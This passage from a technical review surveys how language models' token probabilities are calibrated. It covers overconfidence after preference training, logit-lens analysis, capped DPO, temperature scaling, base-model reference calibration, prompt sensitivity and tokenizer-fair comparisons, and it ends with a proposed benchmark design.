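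All six models were more confident when the answer appeared in the assistant's message. The average difference was 0.16 when the researchers measured the probability of the token "true", 0.18 when the model stated a percentage, and 0.27 when it chose from a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with differences of 0.08, 0.11 and 0.22.

Only one option can be correct, so a model's confidence in the four options should add up to 100 percent. On average, the totals were 135 to 243 percent for answers from the user and 198 to 315 percent for answers from the assistant, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. Better answers can't explain the assistant's higher totals, because both totals cover the same four options. Part of the difference may come from wording, since one version of the percentage question asked about "your answer" and the other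 about "the answer".

The result suggests that when a model is asked to check its own answer, presenting the answer as coming from the user is a simple way to improve calibration. On MMLU, this lowered ECE by an average of 0.10 to 0.26, depending on the method. It improves the model's judgment of the answer but does not change the next-token probabilities with which the model wrote it.

### Where the confidence appears in the network

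A language model processes text in a series of layers, and normally only the last one produces logits. The "logit lens" applies the final scoring step to earlier layers to estimate what the model would predict at each one. Huang and colleagues used it on answers with a confidence of at least 0.95.

In the 32-layer Mistral-7B, the gap between the top two logits stayed below about 0.3 through layer 26, then grew to more than 4 within three layers. A gap of 4 makes the top token about 55 times as probable as the second. When asked for the capital of Saskatchewan, the post-trained Qwen3-8B answered "Saskatoon", the province's largest city, with a confidence of 0.987. The correct answer, Regina, ranked second at layer 16 but 14th just before the final layer.

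This late jump does not identify errors, because it also occurred when confident answers were right, and in the base model when it was confident, which was rare. A large final gap was guaranteed because the researchers selected answers that ended above 0.95. Post-training changed how often such gaps occurred on questions the model got wrong.

The network's middle layers retain some information about whether an answer is correct, but the final probabilities apparently reflect it poorly. Simple classifiers applied to these layers could distinguish confident right answers from confident wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.81, both in the base model and after ten rounds of DPO.

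### Changing the training

Since DPO always gains from a wider gap, Huang and colleagues put a ceiling on it. Once βΔ passes the ceiling, the loss stops falling and the pair no longer affects the model. The ceiling is

3.8 × exp(−H / log V)

where H is the entropy of the original model's next-token distribution and V is the size of the vocabulary. It is 3.8 if the original model was certain and about 1.4 if it considered all tokens equally likely, so training can add less confidence where the model had little to begin with.

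The researchers compared the ceiling with standard DPO by training an already post-trained Mistral-7B on 3,000 preference pairs. After eight passes through the data, the model trained with the ceiling made 1,559 confident errors, 35 percent fewer than the 2,409 made with standard DPO. After one pass, the reduction was only 2.4 percent. The model made 1,615 confident errors before this training began, so the ceiling mostly prevented prolonged training from adding more and removed little of the existing overconfidence. ECE still rose with the ceiling, from 0.279 after one pass to 0.363 after ten.

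A reward can also include a target frequency. *Narrow Decision Models* describes one that pays

reward = (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) − probability of the answer

If a model gives an answer a probability of 0.9 but the answer is right only 60 percent of the time, the average reward for that answer is −0.3, so training lowers its probability. At 0.6 the average reward is zero, and training stops lowering the probability. On average, training with this reward lowers the Brier score, a proper scoring rule.

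*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) has the model state its confidence along with its answer, and adds a Brier score for that confidence to the usual reward for a correct answer. This rewards the model for stating its confidence accurately, but not for making the answer's token probabilities match its accuracy.

### Why one temperature can't fix every prompt

The simplest way to correct overconfidence after training is to raise the temperature, which lowers high probabilities without changing which answer ranks first. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that a version of their model trained on human preferences looked very miscalibrated, but that a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected the problem on three tests. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause distortions that changing the temperature couldn't correct.

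A single temperature adjusts all equally confident predictions in the same way. Suppose a model answers 1,000 two-choice questions. It gives its answers a probability of 0.999 on 900 easy questions and gets 99.9 percent of them right. On the other 100, which are hard, it gives its answers a probability of 0.95 but gets only 60 percent right. The ECE is 0.035, all of it from the hard questions.

Lowering the probability on the hard questions from 0.95 to 0.60 takes a temperature of about 7.3. This also lowers the probability on the easy questions from 0.999 to 0.72, although those answers are still right 99.9 percent of the time. The hard questions are now calibrated, but the overall ECE has risen to 0.25. A lower temperature would reduce the probabilities on the easy questions less, but it would leave the model overconfident on the hard ones.

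The effect of temperature also depends on the number of alternatives. At a temperature of 2.5, a probability of 0.99 falls to 0.86 if one other answer has the remaining 0.01. If 1,000 tokens share that 0.01 equally, the 0.99 falls to 0.09, because the temperature raises each of their probabilities. A temperature that gives calibrated probabilities over four answer letters could therefore make the probability of " Paris" far too low over a full vocabulary.

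How well a single temperature works also depends on the text used to choose it. Tan and colleagues used labeled questions and reduced the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on TriviaQA from 0.173 to 0.023. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, used general instructions and responses, and reduced the ECE of Llama 2 7B Chat on TriviaQA only from 0.221 to 0.187. They explain that few tokens in ordinary responses state an answer or a fact, so the temperature mostly suits the other tokens.

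### A temperature for each token

Xie and colleagues trained a small extra layer that uses the model's internal state to set a separate temperature at each position. In principle, it can keep the probability of " Paris" near 1 while lowering the probability of an obscure author's name.

The layer's training loss depends on whether the model's top token was right. The layer learns to raise that token's probability when it was right and to spread probability evenly over the vocabulary when it was wrong. If the two cases have equal weight and the probabilities can take any values, the loss is lowest when the top token's probability almost equals its accuracy.

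For Llama 2 7B Chat, ECE fell from 0.298 to 0.125 on MMLU, from 0.221 to 0.069 on TriviaQA and from 0.507 to 0.197 on TruthfulQA, although the layer had been trained on unrelated instructions. Results for Qwen 7B Chat were mixed. Its ECE on TriviaQA fell only from 0.272 to 0.254, and a simpler method did slightly better.

### The base model as a reference

A well-calibrated base model can help correct the post-trained model's probabilities without labeled answers. Tan and colleagues had the post-trained model answer a question, then fed the answer to the base model and used the average probability it gave the answer's tokens as the confidence score. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, this reduced ECE on TriviaQA from 0.173 to 0.031. On SQuAD, a harder set of questions, ECE fell only from 0.526 to 0.296.

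Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, use the base model only to choose a temperature for the post-trained model. The obvious method, picking the temperature that brings the two models' probabilities closest together, fails when their top answers differ. Suppose the post-trained model's top answer among four options is B, and the base model gives B a probability of only 0.10. Raising the temperature lowers the post-trained model's probability for B, but never below 0.25, so the best match for that question is an infinite temperature, even if B is correct.

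One solution is to use only questions on which both models choose the same answer. On MMLU, this reduced the ECE of Gemma 3 12B Instruct from 0.237 to 0.086, slightly lower than the 0.098 achieved by a temperature chosen with labeled answers. The reference can also be another model's base version, which is useful for GPT-4o because OpenAI has not released its base model. With the base version of Gemma 3 12B as the reference, GPT-4o's ECE on medical exam questions fell from 0.212 to 0.070. The method still needs the probabilities of the post-trained model's answers, which several newer services withhold.

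### What this means for predictable prompts

On a predictable prompt, the base and post-trained models will usually agree. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions of Llama 3.1 8B layer by layer on MMLU. When both chose the same answer, their predictions stayed similar through the layers, and the post-trained model mainly ended up more confident. Their predictions diverged sharply at a middle layer when they chose different answers.

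More confidence in the same answer can be harmless or even helpful. Suppose a base model gives answers like " Paris" a probability of 0.97 because the sentences could continue in other ways, and these answers are true 99.9 percent of the time. If post-training raises the probability to 0.9999, the gap between the probability and the share of answers that are true shrinks from 0.029 to 0.0009. The new probability predicts text less accurately, but that hardly matters to a user who wants to know the capital of France.

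High probabilities are misleading on questions that look as easy as the others but aren't, such as the one about Saskatchewan. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions about capitals, giving 980 right answers a probability of 0.999 and 20 wrong ones 0.987. The ECE is only about 0.02, but the errors have almost the same probability as the right answers. If the model had given the errors 0.6, a user could easily have picked them out to check.

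Confident errors seem to be less common for familiar facts. Huang and colleagues found that 8.9 percent of LLaMA-3.1-8B Instruct's confident answers were wrong on PopQA, which has many obscure subjects, compared with 3.1 percent on TriviaQA. Neither set consists of prompts as predictable as "The capital of France is", so the error rate on prompts like that could be much lower.

Small differences between probabilities near 1 remain somewhat informative about correctness after post-training. Among confident answers, the entropy of the final distribution separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.69 for Mistral-7B and 0.73 for Qwen3-8B. Discarding the 20 percent of confident answers with the highest entropy raised accuracy from 74.6 to 77.7 percent for Mistral-7B and from 73.8 to 79.3 percent for Qwen3-8B.

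## How confidence varies with the prompt and the model

A model's confidence varies a great deal even when its weights stay the same. It depends on how much text comes before the token, what kind of token it is, how familiar the answer is and the wording of the prompt. Comparing two models fairly requires holding these factors constant, which is difficult when the models divide text into different tokens.

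### Longer contexts

Scheibner and colleagues found near-certain predictions both in long web pages and in the other English texts they tested. They ran four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on nine collections, including Wikipedia, BBC news, summaries of stories and two sets of poems. Their most detailed measurements used 4,096 tokens from each of 61,280 web pages.

Average entropy fell as the context grew. About half of the drop came from a growing share of predictions with near-zero entropy, and the rest came from the other predictions slowly becoming more concentrated. On web pages, log loss was still falling after about 10,000 characters. Poems were harder to predict, and their loss seemed to level off.

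These are averages, so extra text doesn't make every prediction more reliable. If a long document repeats a mistake, the model can assign a higher probability to repeating it.

Scheibner and colleagues trained one of the four models themselves and tracked its predictions during training. Predictions after short contexts soon came close to their final quality, while those after long contexts improved much more slowly. Two models that do equally well on five-word prompts may therefore differ in how much certainty they gain from a long document.

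### Kinds of token

*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured certainty in text that models wrote themselves. Five reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, produced 660,480 responses to competition mathematics problems and graduate-level science questions. The researchers sorted the tokens by the characters they contain. The confidence column below gives the geometric mean of the top token's probability, calculated from the study's averages.

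| Kind of token | Top-token confidence | Entropy over the top 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Word-like text | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Punctuation and formatting | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| Mathematical symbols | 0.93 | 0.16 |
| Digits | 0.98 | 0.05 |

Word-like text had the lowest average certainty for every combination of model and test. Certainty also rose within words. In two-token words, average entropy fell from 0.45 at the first token to 0.05 at the second. The first token largely determines which word the model is writing, and later tokens complete its spelling, like the "e" after "includ".

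A response full of formulas will tend to have a higher average confidence than one in prose, whether or not either is right. Confidence in digits is probably high largely because a model working through a calculation often copies numbers it has already written. A model could be much less confident in digits it has to recall, such as those in a date of birth.

### Easy questions and right answers

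High average confidence can mean that a question is easy for the model, or that this particular answer is right. Zhou and colleagues separate the two with a hypothetical example in which a model answers two questions ten times each. Its certainty is 1 for all ten answers to the first question, nine of which are right, and 0 for all ten answers to the second, one of which is right.

Pooling all 20 answers gives 100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher certainty in 81 pairs and ties in 18. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.81 + 0.09, or 0.9. Within each question every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. The certainty score can therefore be used to tell which question is easier, but not to choose among answers to the same question.

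Real models showed a milder version of this. For comparisons between questions, the researchers measured how often a model was more certain, on average, about the question it answered correctly more often. Using the top token's log-probability as the measure of certainty, the result was 0.659 between questions and 0.528 within them, where 0.5 is chance. The gap between the logits of the first and twentieth tokens did better, at 0.740 and 0.615.

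Part of the difference comes from the choice of questions, because only questions with both right and wrong answers can count toward the second figure. On those questions alone, the logit gap scored 0.666 between questions, and the remaining difference from 0.615 could be due to chance. A clear difference remained for the top token's log-probability.

The AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.73 reported earlier for confident answers after post-training come from comparing answers to different questions, so they are more useful for judging whether confidence can show which questions to check than whether it can show which of several answers to the same question to trust.

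Certainty in the first 1,000 tokens of a response already indicated how hard the question was, but most of the evidence about whether the answer was right came near the end. Zhou and colleagues used early certainty to decide how many responses to generate and late certainty to weight the responses' votes. This used 82 percent fewer tokens than a simple majority vote over 256 responses and raised accuracy from 78.7 to 79.5 percent.

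### Familiar answers

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found in *Embers of autoregression* that GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of messages when the answer was a likely sentence and 13 percent when it was an unlikely one, even though each message has only one correct decoding, however common the sentence is.

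They explain the difference with Bayes' rule:

P(answer | coded text) ∝ P(coded text | answer) × P(answer)

A model that reads the letters imperfectly also relies on the second factor, how likely each answer is as text. If it read them perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every wrong answer and the second wouldn't matter. In one test, the correct decoding was "their names were chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 wrote "changed". Suppose the first factor is 20 times as large for "chanted", but the second is 100 times as large for "changed" because that word is more common in such a sentence. The product is then 5 times as large for "changed", which gives it a probability of 0.83.

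Accuracy also depended on how common the cipher itself was in web text. GPT-4 was right at least half the time with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common, and less than 3 percent of the time with any other shift. The study measured accuracy but not probabilities, so it can't show whether GPT-4 was less confident when it was wrong.

The latest direct repetition appears to be from October 2024, when the same group tested OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) report in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* that the model's accuracy ranged from 47 percent on the least likely answers to 92 percent on the most likely. It also used more reasoning tokens on unlikely answers. With likely answers, it did about equally well at shifts of 12 and 13.

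Later cipher studies address somewhat different questions. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) found that accuracy was higher on English words than on random strings, and that it declined from the first character of the output to the third. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models random letters and asked which shift had produced them. All shifts were equally plausible, but every model favored some over others, and the favored shifts differed between models.

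None of this measures the accuracy of current models, and the 2024 percentages are best treated as historical. The explanation also predicts that the effect shrinks as models get better at reading the letters. In the example, if the letters favored "chanted" by 10,000 to 1, the product would favor it by 100 to 1.

### The same answer after different prompts

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept the answer fixed and changed only the text before it. They asked five post-trained models questions from four data sets, prompting each for its best guess and the probability that the guess was right. They then measured the probability of the same answer after other prompts, using the geometric mean of its token probabilities.

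The answers had an average probability of 0.149 after a bare question followed by "Answer:" and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced them. Yet the average ECE was almost the same, at 0.309 and 0.308, because the errors went in opposite directions. Average confidence was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and data set after the bare question, and above accuracy in all 20 after the original prompt. The ranking of the answers by probability also changed, and AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757.

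Most of the shift came from instructing the model to give only a short guess. Without that instruction, a chat model can start a full sentence, which probably leaves little probability for the bare name. The comparison also favored the original prompt, because the model had chosen each answer under that prompt. Answers the model wrote under a different prompt scored 0.187 lower than these after the original prompt, but the two sets differed by only 0.008 after the bare question.

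The shift also appeared in models with up to 72 billion parameters and was weaker in base models. Changes that seem even less relevant, such as reordering the colors in the marble prompts, can also affect confidence.

### When sources disagree

Some websites give the height of Mount Bartle Frere, in Australia, as 1,622 meters, although a 2016 survey measured 1,611. *Exploring token probabilities in the OpenAI completion playground*, a blogger's essay, compares the probabilities that OpenAI's models assign to the two figures. After "The height of Mount Bartle Frere, in metres, is 1,", GPT-3.5 gave "611" a probability of 75 percent and "622" 24 percent, while GPT-4o gave them 99.3 and 0.7 percent. In 500 samples at temperature 1, GPT-4o produced "611" 494 times, which fits those probabilities.

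The blogger then put the irrelevant sentence "There is $1,622 in my bank account." before the prompt. GPT-4o gave "622" a probability of 67.9 percent and "611", the correct height, 32.1 percent. The odds in favor of the correct height fell from about 142 to 1 to about 1 to 2, a factor of 300.

The same factor of 300 would matter little for an answer without a serious rival. If the odds on " Paris" were a million to one, dividing them by 300 would still leave more than 3,000 to 1. A probability of 0.993 on a disputed figure is therefore more fragile than it looks. The essay attributes the reversal to GPT-4o's having learned both heights. Copying from the context probably contributed, because the balance repeats the exact digits of the older figure.

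Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro ignored the bank balance but gave the older height when asked for a table of Australia's highest points. These few trials on models from 2024 illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is.

### How stable is the top token?

A probability alone doesn't show how easily a different prompt would overturn the prediction. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, propose a measure based on the context vector, the list of numbers from which the model computes its logits. It estimates how far this vector can move before the next-token distribution changes by a chosen amount ε:

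stability = ε / √(Σᵢ pᵢ² × ‖wᵢ − μ‖²)

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i, wᵢ is the model's stored vector for that token, and μ is the probability-weighted average of these vectors. The double bars denote a vector's length.

If only two tokens are possible and their vectors are a distance D apart, the formula reduces to

stability = ε / (√2 × p(1 − p) × D)

Two prompts can both give their top token a probability of 0.99 but differ in how stable that probability is. If the vectors for a prompt's top two tokens are close together, moving the context vector changes both logits by similar amounts, so the gap between them barely changes.

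The measure shouldn't be read as a safe distance. The formula holds only for small movements, but the study sets ε to 1, which is large on a scale where even two completely different distributions are at most √2 apart. In the two-token example at 0.99, the measure gives a stability of about 71/D, but a movement of only 4.6/D in the right direction would make the tokens equally likely.

When the distribution is spread out, stability is also a poor guide to whether the top token will stay on top. On 309 varied prompts, stability correlated at 0.95 with how spread out the distribution was, so flat distributions counted as stable even though a small change could put another token first. On 360 prompts with confident predictions, stability correlated at 0.62 with the gap between the top two logits, which is closer to what a user would want to know.

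Stable predictions can also be wrong. On one grade-school arithmetic problem, adding the clarification "7 days" cut accuracy from 100 percent to zero while stability rose from 8 to 47. In another version of the prompt, the top token was about 80,000 times as probable as the second most probable token, but the answer was still wrong. Most of these experiments used one model, Llama 3.1 8B.

### What a prompt can make a model predict

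In *Distribution Prompting*, Wang, Zhu and Shi (2025) chose a next-token distribution and searched for a prompt that would make a fixed model produce it. They used both prompts made of real tokens and soft prompts, which are made of vectors that don't have to match any token. The four models ranged from GPT-2 to Llama 3 8B.

Near-certain distributions were among the easiest to produce. With soft prompts, the error was close to zero for targets with very low entropy, rose for moderate entropy, and fell again as the targets approached an even spread over the vocabulary. Models with random weights showed the same pattern, so learning from text doesn't cause it.

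A likely reason is that the model computes about 100,000 logits from a context vector of a few thousand numbers, so it can't set them all independently. To favor one token, the vector mainly has to point toward that token's stored vector. Matching thousands of arbitrary, unequal probabilities is much harder. Target distributions with moderate entropy were easier to match when a few tokens stood out. Distributions taken from language models were also easier to match than random ones, even when they came from a model with a different tokenizer.

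The researchers generated the low-entropy targets from random logits, so a model can be almost certain of a token without any knowledge that supports it. However, nobody can type a soft prompt, and prompts made of real tokens generally matched their targets less closely. The experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary prompts cause this unfounded certainty.

### Fair comparisons between models

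Average confidence per token is not a fair way to compare models with different tokenizers. Suppose two models both give the word "Tupelo" a probability of about 0.6. The first model's tokenizer keeps the word whole, while the second model's tokenizer splits it into two tokens, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.99. The second model's average confidence per token is then 0.795, and half of its predictions are above 0.95, although both models give the whole word about the same probability.

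Log loss per token has the same defect. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) illustrates this with untrained models that give every token the same probability. The loss per token is then log V, where V is the vocabulary size, so the model with the smallest vocabulary scores best even though no model has learned anything.

Researchers commonly divide the total loss by the number of bytes in the text instead:

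loss per byte = tokens per byte × loss per token

A larger vocabulary encodes text in fewer tokens per byte but raises an untrained model's loss per token, and the two effects don't cancel. On English web text, untrained models got their best score with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that no measure can simultaneously give the best score only to the true distribution, give identical predictions the same score, and rate all untrained models equally.

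Loss per byte has the first two properties, so it is still a reasonable way to compare how well models predict a given text. It doesn't show which model knows more. Among models that differed mainly in their tokenizer, its correlations with scores on four benchmarks ranged from −0.30 to 0.02. It is less suitable for comparing languages because, as *Apples to Apples?* (2026) points out, the same content can take more bytes in one script than in another.

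For a multiple-choice question, the loss on the correct answer separates into two parts:

−log P(correct answer) = −log P(any listed answer) − log P(correct answer | a listed answer)

Across 49 models, changing the tokenizer mostly altered the total probability on the answer letters, which does not affect accuracy. One model may therefore give the right answer less probability than another only because it more often begins its reply with something else. Rescaling the probabilities to sum to one over the answer letters removes this difference. Letters are also convenient because each is a single token in every main tokenizer that *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* examined.

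### Differences in size and family

Contexts that get similar predictions from one model can also get similar predictions from another, even when the two models give different probabilities. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, ran ten models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters on the same natural text and measured how far apart each model's predictions were for every pair of contexts. The order of these distances was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.88.

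The models' predictions for any one context differed much more. For pairs of models with the same tokenizer, the median distance between predictions was 0.30 to 0.71 on a scale that runs to about 1.41. If there were only two possible tokens and one model gave a token a probability of 0.99, the other model would give it roughly 0.85 at a distance of 0.30 and 0.46 at a distance of 0.71.

To compare models with different tokenizers, Picozzi also converted each prediction into a distribution over the first byte of the following text. This makes the comparison fair, but it discards most of the information on prompts such as "The capital of France is", because " Paris", " a" and " the" all begin with a space. Whole-word probabilities, corrected for word boundaries, would be more useful for such prompts.

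Some differences between models arise by chance during training. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) compares models that differ only in the random numbers used in training. Their predictions became more similar for frequent words and function words such as "the", but sometimes ended further apart on other tokens than they had begun. A comparison of two model families should therefore show that they differ by more than two training runs of the same model do.

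Model size matters most when a prompt has many reasonable answers. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), Llama models chose travel destinations while playing 20 different people. The models with 70 and 405 billion parameters had the same top choice in only 30 percent of cases. We would expect far more agreement on prompts where the predictable next token is " Paris". Larger Pythia models match people's cloze answers more closely, but that doesn't establish how size affects confidence on such predictable prompts.

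The strongest models are the hardest to include in calibration studies because many don't return token probabilities. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) could compare these probabilities only for OpenAI's models, up to GPT-5.4.

### A common set of predictable prompts

No study from 2026 appears to have compared both the confidence and the accuracy of several models on the same set of predictable prompts. Picozzi used ordinary text, while Huang and colleagues used trivia questions that were often hard.

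A suitable test would draw prompts separately from known facts, set phrases, rules (such as sums) and copied text (such as booking references), and choose them all before anyone saw a model's output. There are fewer common facts than possible sums or booking references, so the results for facts would be less precise. The test would present each prompt in several wordings, to measure how much the wording affects confidence, and after both short and long contexts.

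The models should have open weights and run at temperature 1, with probabilities computed for whole words over the full vocabulary. Post-trained models should receive each prompt with and without their chat template. Factual prompts need two answer keys, one for what writers usually put next and one for what is true.

Different models will assign probabilities above 0.99 on different prompts, and a model that does so only on the easiest ones will make fewer errors in those predictions. The report should therefore give error rates both for each model's own predictions above 0.99 and for the prompts on which all the models exceeded 0.99.

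Testing models on the same prompts also makes small differences between them easier to detect. Suppose two models both answer nearly all of 3,000 prompts correctly, but the first misses 12 that the second gets right, and the second misses 3 that the first gets right. If the models were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 3.5 percent of the time. The prompts that both answered correctly don't affect this comparison, so even a test with few errors can distinguish the models.
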